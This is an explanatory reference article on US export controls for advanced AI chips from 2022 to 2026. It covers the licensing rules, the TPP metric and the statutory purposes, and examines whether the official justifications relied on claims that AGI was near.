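# AGI timelines in the official reasons for US AI chip export controls

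## What are the US chip controls, and what is a claim about AI timelines?

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a government license before sending China the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips or many of the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS has revised them repeatedly under Presidents Biden and Trump, most recently in November 2026.

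Officials' older argument for the controls is that advanced chips would improve the Chinese armed forces' weapons, intelligence and military planning. A newer argument concerns AI itself. In its strongest form, the argument is that AI could soon change economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that whoever has the most chips at that point will gain a lasting advantage.

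The difference matters for policy because a chip control mostly delays China. China gets fewer good chips for some years, and in the meantime has a stronger motive to build its own. The delay may cover the whole period that matters if AI of that kind is four years away, but may end long before such AI arrives if it is thirty years away. This is why it matters how far the official case has relied on an expectation that such AI was near.

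### Why chips matter, and who makes them

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. To train a model, a developer's computers repeatedly run examples through it, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and an advanced AI chip performs a great many of these operations at once.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Suppose a model needs 10^25 operations. The A100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2020, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single A100 would need about 1,000 years. Nvidia's later H100 would need about 320 years. Developers therefore run thousands of chips together, and a developer limited to slower chips must buy, power and connect more of them. Companies also need chips to run a trained model.

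Nvidia and its American rival AMD design many of the leading chips but outsource the manufacturing, mostly to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes them in factories known as foundries. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that sells the lithography machines used for the finest circuit patterns, and on American and Japanese suppliers for much of its other equipment. No country controls the whole supply chain, but American software and tools are used at so many stages that the US government can claim authority over chips that never enter the United States.

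### How the licensing rules work

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090 on the list, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. A company that wants to ship a listed item to a covered destination must apply to BIS for a license. Someone abroad must also apply before sending the item to another country or, in some cases, transferring it to a new owner in the same country.

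How much a license requirement restricts exports depends on the policy officials follow when they review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it, while under a presumption of approval they grant it unless they have a reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no default. Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which first imposed the chip controls, applied a presumption of denial to most applications for China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to more countries. It kept the presumption of denial for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Other covered destinations got a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed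 country. The government can therefore tighten or loosen the controls considerably by changing the review policy, without changing the list of chips.

The Entity List restricts exports to particular buyers. It names foreign companies, institutes and individuals, and exporters need a license to send them goods that other buyers in the same country might receive without one.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls beyond American territory. It covers certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan that uses American tools, the chip can fall under US regulations, and the foundry may need permission from Washington to deliver it. In October 2023 BIS put two Chinese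 chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List with a special designation. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that this designation required foundries to get a BIS license before sending those developers their chips.

For years the controls also had a large gap, because BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over the internet. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centers could therefore offer remote use of chips to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license. For example, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. BIS moved to close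 most of this gap in November 2026.

Most of the chip controls are interim final rules, which take legal effect before BIS has considered public comments. The 2022 rule took effect in stages on October 7, 12 and 21, while the comment period ran until December 12. Each rule opens with a preamble in which BIS explains what it is doing and why, and these preambles are the most formal record of the government's reasons.

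### How the rules measure a chip

Since 2023 the controls have relied on a figure called total processing performance (TPP). It combines a chip's speed with the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

In the regulations, the formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, and the 2 is needed because each operation includes a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' speed figures normally count both already, so the shorter formula gives the same result.

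An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. An H100 performs about 989 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the result by quoting a different number format. The A100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at 624 trillion operations a second, but 624 × 8 is still 4,992. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

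In 2023, BIS set one of its main limits at a TPP of 4,800, which the A100 exceeds by 4 percent. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the easier treatment of exports to China from January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, provided that their memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between chip and memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H100's TPP is well below the 21,000 limit.

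BIS has also begun to apply TPP to whole data centers. Its November 2026 rule sets the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s.

### The measures since 2022

The controls have changed direction over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security widened them in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Six weeks later, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and the weights of some AI models.

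Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. They never had to comply, because on May 13 the Trump administration announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime, as the same firm reported in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The framework remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. During that time, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the treatment of some chip exports to China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then formally repealed the framework and added new restrictions.

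| Date | Instrument | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS interim final rule | License requirement for advanced AI chips going to China; controls on chipmaking items and supercomputer uses; new foreign direct product rules |
| October 25, 2023 (in force November 17) | BIS interim final rule | Revised chip thresholds; more countries covered |
| December 5, 2024 | BIS interim final rule | Further foreign direct product rules; revised controls on advanced computing and chipmaking items |
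| January 15, 2025 | BIS interim final rule (the diffusion framework) | Worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips; new control on some model weights |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announcement | Framework to be rescinded, with no enforcement meanwhile |
| July 2025 | Nvidia announcement | US government to license sales to China of the H20, a chip with reduced performance |
| December 8, 2025 | Presidential announcement | Sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, for a 25 percent fee to the government |
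| January 15, 2026 | BIS final rule | Case-by-case review, in place of a presumption of denial, for certain chips going to China and Macau |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS interim final rule | License requirement for chips in data centers that give companies based in China and other embargoed places large-scale remote access; five more countries covered; formal repeal of the framework |

### What counts as a timeline claim

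A timeline claim is a statement about when AI will reach some very high level of capability, or how soon a lead in AI will become decisive. People use several terms for that level of capability, often loosely.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its capabilities, and means AI that changes economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. One could arrive before the other. A system that was superb at chip design and materials science but useless at law might transform an economy without being AGI, and an AGI that was very expensive to run might change little for some years. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields, so a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is a much stronger claim than a forecast of AGI by 2030.

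There is also the idea of a critical window, a limited period in which a lead in AI is thought to settle long-term advantage.

Officials rarely state a forecast outright, so it helps to grade how explicit their statements are. The scale below is a reading aid created for this reference. Officials do not use it, and the example sentences are invented.

| Level | What the statement claims | Invented example |
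|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about future AI | "These chips help China's military design missiles." |
| 1 | AI will grow more capable, with no date | "As AI models improve, the chips behind them will matter more and more to our security." |
| 2 | A short period will be decisive | "The next few years will determine who leads in AI for a generation." |
| 3 | AGI or its equivalent will come soon, or by a date | "We expect AI that can do almost any office job by 2029." |

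Level 2 language is weak evidence of a level 3 belief. An official might think the next five years are decisive because China will have good chip factories of its own after that, and hold no view about AGI. Mentioning a year is also not enough on its own for level 3. Reporting that a government hopes to lead the world in AI by a certain date is not a prediction of what AI will be able to do by then.

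The grade also applies to the statement, not the person who made it. An official who privately expected AGI within three years could still write a preamble at level 0. If that official later describes the expectation in an interview, the interview is evidence of what one official believed, not of the reason the government gave. An outside analyst's guess about the official's motives is even weaker evidence.

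### Strong words and missing dates

The term "super intelligence" in official US documents can mislead. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with this term, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that it became the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. It did not yet have a legal definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one.

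BIS published its November rule before those 60 days were up. BIS explains in a footnote that, because of the order, it uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the phrase "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". Under this usage, even an A100, a 2020 design, is a super intelligence chip. The phrase alone would score 0 on the scale.

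An argument for the controls can treat AI as important without making a claim about timelines. Governments restrict the sale of missile engines without predicting a breakthrough in rocketry, and they can restrict AI chips because of what AI already does. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China’s AI*, describes one aim of the controls as keeping American leadership in "the computing capabilities that undergird AI advances". That is an equally good reason for the controls whether AGI arrives next year or never.

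The government can have reasons to act quickly that don't depend on how fast AI is advancing. For example, some commenters on the 2022 rule wanted more time before such rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That argument depends on how quickly customers can place orders.

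## What reasons does export control law ask officials to give?

Congress listed the purposes of export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and BIS may use its powers only to pursue them. Officials who draft a preamble therefore have a reason to choose arguments that fit the list, even if they have others in mind. But the list allows more than military arguments, and courts barely check the reasons BIS gives, so the absence of AGI from a preamble may still be evidence of what its drafters expected from AI.

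### The purposes in the statute

Section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lists the accepted reasons for export controls. Its first paragraph requires officials to weigh the effects on the American economy fully before they use a control, and limits controls to what one of two purposes makes necessary. The first is to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country in a way that harms US national security. The second is to significantly further US foreign policy or meet a declared international obligation.

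The second paragraph contains seven more specific purposes:

- to keep items out of weapons of mass destruction, destabilizing arms build-ups, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure
- to preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States
- to strengthen the American defense industry
- to carry out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy
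- to meet international commitments, including those to multilateral export control groups
- to help US forces operate alongside those of NATO members and other close allies
- to keep national security controls focused on core technologies that could pose a serious threat

Most of these purposes are military. An official can justify controlling a chip by showing that it helps China design missiles, without making any claim about the future of AI.

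The third paragraph is much broader. In it, Congress declared that national security requires the United States to maintain "its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors". In section 4812, Congress also told the president to maintain that leadership when using export controls, and to protect American technological advances from unauthorized transfer abroad. An official who believed that AGI was close, and that the first country to build it would stay ahead for decades, could have cited these passages without stretching their meaning much.

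But the leadership paragraph also supports an argument against controls. Congress added that leadership depends on American companies being competitive in global markets, and it told officials to keep evaluating how controls affect both leadership and competitiveness. A chip company can reply that losing sales in China leaves it with less money for research and sends its customers to Chinese rivals. Officials have to answer that objection if they rely on technological leadership, but can mostly avoid it if they rely on missile design. They must consider the economy in either case, but in the leadership argument the economic effects are part of the national security question.

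The military wording also allows for forecasts, because a country's military *potential* includes forces it does not yet have. Nothing in section 4811 limits officials to weapons that already exist, so an official could argue that chips sold this year would train models that transform the Chinese armed forces five years from now. That claim would be harder to support with evidence than one about missile design, but it would be the kind of argument Congress described.

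### The special procedure for new technologies

Congress also created a procedure for technologies too new to be on the ordinary control lists. Export lawyers call it section 1758, after its number in ECRA. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires the president to lead a permanent process in which several departments look for such technologies. A technology qualifies if it is "essential to the national security of the United States" and is not already in certain other categories of critical technology.

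The departments must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. They can use classified intelligence, but they must give the public notice and a chance to comment. Once they identify a technology, the Commerce Department must, with some exceptions, require a license to export it to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is one of those countries. The State Department must then propose the same control to the relevant multilateral group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, the government may decide whether national security still justifies applying the control alone.

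A claim about AI timelines would fit most naturally under section 1758 of ECRA. There, Congress instructed the Commerce Department to have an advisory committee identify technologies "that may be developed over a period of 5 years or 10 years". If BIS had used section 1758 for AI chips in 2022, it could have drawn on the committee's view of what might exist by 2027 or 2032, and outside experts could have commented on the case for control.

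In the part of the October 2022 preamble on chipmaking equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it was not issuing a section 1758 rule, which would have involved a comment period, because of "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". For the chips, it referred to "immediate concerns" about China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use them in harmful ways. Both passages score 0 on the scale of explicitness because they are about what China was already doing, not about AI soon becoming much more powerful.

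BIS might have had trouble moving faster under section 1758. The section allows "interim controls" only for technologies that the departments have identified, and identifying them includes public comment. Urgency is therefore a plausible reason for bypassing the procedure. Bypassing it also meant that BIS issued its most important AI control without the one process that would have directed officials to look five or ten years ahead.

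### "Regional stability" as a reason for control

Items on the BIS control list have one or more official reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism. For advanced chips going to China, BIS chose regional stability as the reason.

The category is much older than the chip controls. According to the Department of Commerce's *Regional Stability* (2005), the category traditionally covered items designed or modified for military use, along with some civilian goods that could help make military equipment. In fiscal year 2004, the department approved 3,383 export licenses under this heading, of which 2,767 were for cameras that can see in the dark or detect heat. It refused ten applications.

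The department had also used regional stability as the reason for controls that other countries did not share. In March 2004 it changed the reason for controlling certain searchlights, bayonets and marine boilers from national security to regional stability. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, had stopped covering these items, and the export law of the time limited how long the United States could keep a national security control by itself. The chip controls were similar in 2022 because no multilateral group had adopted them. The Bureau of Industry and Security described them as unilateral and said it would replace them if such a group adopted its own controls.

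The eCFR's *Regional stability*, the regulation's online text as of June 2026, directs officials to consider whether an export could strengthen any country's armed forces in a way that would upset a region's "military balance". This test applies to advanced chips, among other items. Chips also have a separate, far more detailed review policy, under which officials look at a chip's total processing performance and memory bandwidth, its destination, and where the buyer and its parent company have their headquarters. Officials can apply most of these criteria without judging the military balance in East Asia.

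By then the "regional stability" heading also covered the weights of some AI models, which the diffusion framework had added in January 2025. The license requirement for these weights applied worldwide, so it had little to do with the military balance of any particular region. The heading identifies the legal category BIS used, but it is poor evidence of why BIS imposed a control, because BIS has put very different things in that category.

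### How much explanation the law demands

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act when they make rules. An agency normally publishes a proposal, considers public comments and explains its final decision. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court can strike it down if the explanation is inadequate. This is why preambles to environmental or financial rules often run to hundreds of pages of evidence and replies to comments.

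Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security from nearly all of these requirements when it acts under ECRA, including the rulemaking steps and the usual court review. Congress kept one duty to explain, which requires the president to notify a Senate committee and a House committee in advance of any proposed change to the export regulations, "with an explanation of the intent and rationale". Congress did not specify how detailed the explanation must be, and section 4821 does not require anyone to publish it.

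The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the exemption in October 2022. It added that the rule would have been exempt anyway because it involved a US military or foreign affairs function. For the same reason, it said the rule was not a "significant regulatory action", the class of rules for which a presidential order normally requires an assessment of costs and benefits. The bureau did not prepare the usual analysis of effects on small businesses, but it estimated that the rule would add 1,700 license applications a year.

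The law used to require officials to address more questions. In its 2005 review, the Department of Commerce had to address whether regional stability controls were likely to work, how other countries would react, what the controls would cost American industry, and whether buyers could get the same goods elsewhere. The department determined that the harm to the US economy did not exceed the benefit to foreign policy, but did not put a figure on the benefit. Officials can evidently meet a legal duty to give reasons while revealing little about how they reached a decision.

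A textile company's lawsuit shows that courts will do little about a weak explanation. In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, on the Entity List for using forced labor. The provision creating the list refers only to threats such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and dangerous military programs. Human rights appear elsewhere in ECRA, so the company argued that the department had no power to list it for using forced labor.

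Judge Katsas (2022), writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the argument in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*. ECRA also lets the Commerce Department take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law, and protecting human rights is one of the law's purposes. Because Congress had ruled out the usual court review, the company could win only if the department had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Katsas repeated an earlier judge's comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The court also declined to consider whether the department's explanation was adequate, since doing so would restore the review Congress had ruled out.

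The case was about the Entity List rather than chips, and the court decided only whether to suspend the listing while the lawsuit continued. But the decision came less than three months before the first chip controls, and BIS could infer from it that a court was unlikely to strike down a rule for having a non-military reason.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects courts to keep upholding broad national security judgments about the Entity List, but advises BIS to give factual reasons and cite the specific provisions of ECRA it relies on. Officials who follow that advice will give reasons closer to the wording of the statute. The 2022 and 2023 chip rules came before the decision, so it cannot have affected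 what they left out.

### What silence about AGI can show

Military reasons are the safest legal choice for a preamble, and nobody can force BIS to publish the rest of its reasoning. Officials who privately expected AGI within a few years might therefore have written much the same preamble as officials who never thought about it. If so, the lack of any mention of AGI is only weak evidence that it played no part in the decisions.

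The strength of a preamble's silence as evidence depends on how often legal caution would have kept AGI out if officials did have it in mind. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 percent estimate that AGI influenced a rule. If legal caution would have kept that motive out of the preamble 80 percent of the time, silence should lower the estimate to about 44 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.8). If the figure were only 30 percent, the estimate should fall to about 23 percent (0.3 ÷ 1.3). These figures are invented, but they show that silence is weak evidence only if the law has a strong effect on what officials write.

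The law may encourage officials to cite existing weapons programs rather than AGI. A claim about AGI would have raised questions that a claim about nuclear weapons design does not, such as when AGI would arrive and whether China would have its own chips by then. Congress also wrote in section 4811 that controls the United States applies alone should protect "specific" national security and foreign policy interests, and a forecast of an unprecedented technology is a less specific basis than an existing weapons program.

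The legal exemptions also weaken the argument they support. They allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to say little, but they also made it safe to say more. BIS could have added a sentence about where AI was heading to its military reasons, citing the leadership paragraph as authority, with very little risk in court. It did go beyond military reasons in October 2022, when it also cited China's use of AI surveillance against its citizens. By November 2026 it was announcing a rule on "super intelligence" chips. The term was only a new name for AI, but BIS evidently saw no legal need to keep such language out of its announcements.

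ECRA does much more to explain why military reasons appear in the preambles than why AGI does not. Officials may have left AGI out for political reasons, such as not wanting to alarm allies or encourage China to move faster, but that would need its own evidence. Even if the law had kept AGI out of every preamble, the omission would not be evidence either way about whether officials expected AGI soon. Evidence that they did would have to come from what they said elsewhere.

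## What did the October 2022 controls say they were for?

In the preamble to the first chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was using advanced chips to design weapons, plan military operations and watch its own citizens. Three weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), President Biden's adviser had announced the broader goal of keeping the largest possible US lead in the most advanced chips. Neither the bureau nor Sullivan predicted when AI would reach any particular level of capability.

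### The reasons in the preamble

BIS began by saying that advanced chips and supercomputers were already making the Chinese armed forces' decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It said they did the same for autonomous systems used in radar, jamming, signals intelligence and "cognitive electronic warfare", in which software learns to recognize and counter an enemy's transmissions.

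BIS also wrote that China used these computers to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced missiles. A country that does not set off test explosions has to simulate them, which takes a lot of computing power. BIS gave the example of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university. In 2015, BIS had linked two NUDT supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, to work on nuclear explosives.

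BIS also made a shorter argument about human rights. It wrote that China used AI surveillance tools, which depend on processing huge amounts of data, to monitor and track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

BIS then explained why restricting sales to the Chinese military would not be enough. Under a strategy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to remove the barriers that separate civilian research and companies from the armed forces and defense industry. Some older controls applied only if an exporter knew that a product would serve a forbidden military purpose. BIS argued that military-civil fusion had made those controls less effective because exporters had more difficulty knowing how a product would be used.

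Nearly all of these claims are about the present. The preamble's only forward-looking statement about AI is that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030". BIS did not predict that China would succeed, or what AI would be able to do by then. The only US forecast in the preamble is about nuclear weapons. BIS quoted a 2021 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile over the next decade.

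The preamble therefore scores 0 on the scale of explicitness. BIS said it wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for uses that harmed US interests. This assumes that AI can improve, but BIS made no claim about how capable it would become.

### What the rule restricted

The new chip control covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip had to have a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, although BIS did not yet use that name, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and excluding traffic with ordinary memory. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with links rated at 600 gigabytes per second.

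The second condition matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that the condition limited the control to chips meant for data centers and supercomputers. China could still buy powerful chips designed to work in a single machine, such as a game console.

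A separate control covered supercomputers. Exporters needed a license to supply certain items if they knew the items would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could reach at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the size of a room 64 feet square with a 10-foot ceiling.

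BIS also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, restricting their access to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Allen concluded that they could no longer have chips of any kind made abroad. The 28 included universities, national supercomputing centers, chip designers and AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek. BIS said it had originally listed four of them over supercomputers it believed were used in nuclear explosive work, five over very powerful computers and military ties, and seven for supporting the Chinese military or its weapons programs.

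The rest of the rule was about China's ability to make its own chips. BIS required licenses for certain advanced chipmaking machines, and for parts that would help China build such machines itself. It also required a license for any item under its authority if the exporter knew that the item would help a factory in China make any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the processing, at the "16/14 nanometer" generation or newer, or with three-dimensional transistors
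- DRAM chips, used for short-term memory, at 18 nanometers or less
- NAND chips, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

BIS presumed that it would deny most of these applications, but it would decide case by case for factories owned by American or allied companies.

American citizens, permanent residents and companies, along with anyone in the United States, also needed a license to support such a factory, even if they were only servicing a machine made entirely outside the United States. ECRA directs the government to control Americans' involvement in activities such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and foreign military intelligence, so BIS had to connect chip factories to those activities. It argued, for example, that a new transistor design would make chips up to 50 percent faster, and that faster chips were better at modeling nuclear explosions and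 missiles. This legal requirement may be one reason nuclear weapons and missiles are so prominent in the preamble.

When discussing chipmaking, BIS went beyond particular military uses and wrote that China's ability to make these advanced chips "indigenously" would itself be contrary to US interests. This is the closest the preamble comes to the goal Sullivan had announced in September.

### Sullivan's speech and the end of the "sliding scale"

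Sullivan gave his speech on September 16, 2022, at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies technological competition. By then BIS had written to Nvidia and AMD to restrict sales of their best chips to China, and the restrictions had become public on September 1. Besides export controls, Sullivan discussed government investment, attracting foreign scientists and working with allies.

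On export controls, he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He said this no longer suited the strategic environment. Because technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips were "foundational", he argued, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

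CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* describes an older approach that let rivals keep advancing as long as they stayed a few generations behind. The limit on what exporters could sell rose as the best technology improved. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years and is twice as fast as the last. If China may buy chips two generations old, it can always buy chips a quarter as fast as the best ones. If the government instead fixes the limit at the speed of today's best chip, the best chip will be four times as fast as the limit after four years and 32 times as fast after ten.

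BIS chose a fixed limit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, recorded an October 27 event with Estevez, who ran BIS, in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). An audience member asked whether the chip threshold would rise as technology advanced, and Estevez said he expected it to stay where it was. Nvidia's H100, then coming onto the market, already had more than three times the processing power that the rule allowed for a chip with fast links.

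Sullivan's reasons applied to other technologies as well as AI. He said three groups of technologies would be especially important "over the coming decade", namely computing (including microelectronics, quantum systems and AI), biotechnology and clean energy. He called all three "force multipliers", meaning that progress in them would speed up progress elsewhere, and called leadership in each "a national security imperative". He also cited the restrictions the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia that year as evidence that export controls could weaken an adversary's military over time.

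Sullivan's speech scores 1 on the scale of explicitness. He expected advances in computing, including AI, to produce scientific discoveries, economic growth and new military capabilities, but he gave no date for any particular advance in AI. His reference to the coming decade does not raise the score to 2, because he applied it equally to biotechnology and clean energy and did not claim that whoever was ahead at the end of the decade would stay ahead.

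Decades of military and economic rivalry with China would be reason enough to want the largest possible lead in chips, so wanting one does not imply a view about AGI.

### How Estevez and Kendler explained the rule

Officials used both the military argument and the argument about a lead in presenting the rule to the public. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 7 press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Estevez said he aimed to keep sensitive technologies with military applications away from China's military, intelligence and security services. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export licensing, repeated the point about China's AI goal for 2030.

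Kendler combined the two arguments at a briefing for exporters six days later. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), she quoted Sullivan's phrase about the lead and said the new measures were meant to achieve this. The rule's preamble does not contain the phrase, so exporters at the briefing heard a broader official purpose than the one BIS had published.

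She then gave AI as the clearest example of the government's concerns. She quoted a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, that called AI "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology", meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Most of her examples came from the preamble, including military planning, electronic warfare and surveillance, but she added the use of AI to create and spread disinformation. These claims were all about what AI could already do, so they score 0. When an exporter asked how BIS had defined AI, Kendler replied that the controls depended on a chip's technical features and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence".

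Estevez emphasized conventional weapons more. At the CNAS event he said the rule covered the highest-end semiconductors, which China might need for the best sensors, radar and precision-guided weapons, as well as for autonomous vehicles and AI. He said the government's actions were "purely about national security", and denied that it wanted to destroy China's economy or separate it from America's. He also repeated Sullivan's point that the United States was no longer trying to stay two generations ahead, but "just trying to keep ahead".

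The moderator asked why BIS had acted in October instead of waiting for Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies also make chipmaking machines. Estevez answered that "the timing just worked out". He said BIS had finished a very complex rule and wanted to show allies the United States was willing to bear some of the cost itself. He did not mention a decisive period in AI, though the question gave him a natural opening to do so if officials expected one to begin soon.

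In December, Estevez said the controls would slow China's production of the most advanced chips "for a period of time" and added, "They will figure this out," according to Defense News' *How Biden’s microchip ban is curbing China’s AI weapons efforts* (2023). At CNAS he had said that the United States and its allies needed to keep advancing their own technology in the meantime, but he did not say how long the delay had to last to be worthwhile.

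### Do the controls fit their stated purpose?

Many critics doubted that the controls would affect the Chinese military much, because most weapons use older chips. The analyst Paul Triolo made this point about most basic military systems in the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. The newspaper also noted that the main processor in the American F-35 fighter was about as fast as an Intel consumer chip from around 2004, made with 90-nanometer technology. The new limits on Chinese factories began at 16 nanometers, which is several generations more advanced. Weapons take many years to develop, and their designers value stability and resistance to interference more than speed.

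This is a good objection to part of Estevez's case, because he talked about chips for sensors and precision-guided weapons. It is weaker against the preamble, where BIS mostly discussed computers that help people design weapons, analyze intelligence and plan operations. Designers may be able to build a better missile with a new supercomputer, even if the missile itself carries a 20-year-old processor. The high-speed links required by the chip test also matter far more in a data center than inside a missile.

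Later evidence gives the preamble's argument some support. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) discusses a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of thousands of public procurement documents from the Chinese military. The military requested AI systems to combine battlefield data, support commanders' decisions and control unmanned vehicles, and in many cases it also sought American-designed chips to run them. But Bresnick notes that some military AI, particularly for recognizing objects in images, does not need advanced chips, and that many of the requests were for small sums. The documents show what the Chinese military wanted, but not whether better chips had made it much stronger.

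Other critics objected to the harm to civilian research. Supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions can also help researchers develop vaccines, forecast the weather and explore space, and Defense News reported that the rule would hamper all three. Sheehan (2022) argued in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" China's chipmaking, and that their success or failure would affect the global balance of economic and technological power.

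Defenders replied that military-civil fusion had made it impossible to restrict only the Chinese military. Their best evidence came from 2015, when the United States stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to NUDT. According to CSIS, the university kept getting the chips through shell companies and built new world-leading supercomputers with them. Allen concluded that the only realistic way to keep such chips from the Chinese military was to stop selling them to anyone in China.

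That is a strong argument against limiting the ban to military buyers, but it does not show whether the wider ban was proportionate. Judging that would require comparing the military benefit with the civilian harm, and BIS published no estimate of either. Smugglers can also evade a wider ban. In 2026 Bresnick described smuggling as large-scale and widespread, and thought intermediaries were probably supplying the Chinese military with American chips.

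Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked Estevez at the CNAS event whether officials had considered that the rule might damage China's economy more than its military. Estevez answered that such effects could be a consideration, but that national security would outweigh them. He said he had helped to buy American weapons as a Pentagon official, so letting an adversary use American technology "just goes against the grain for me".

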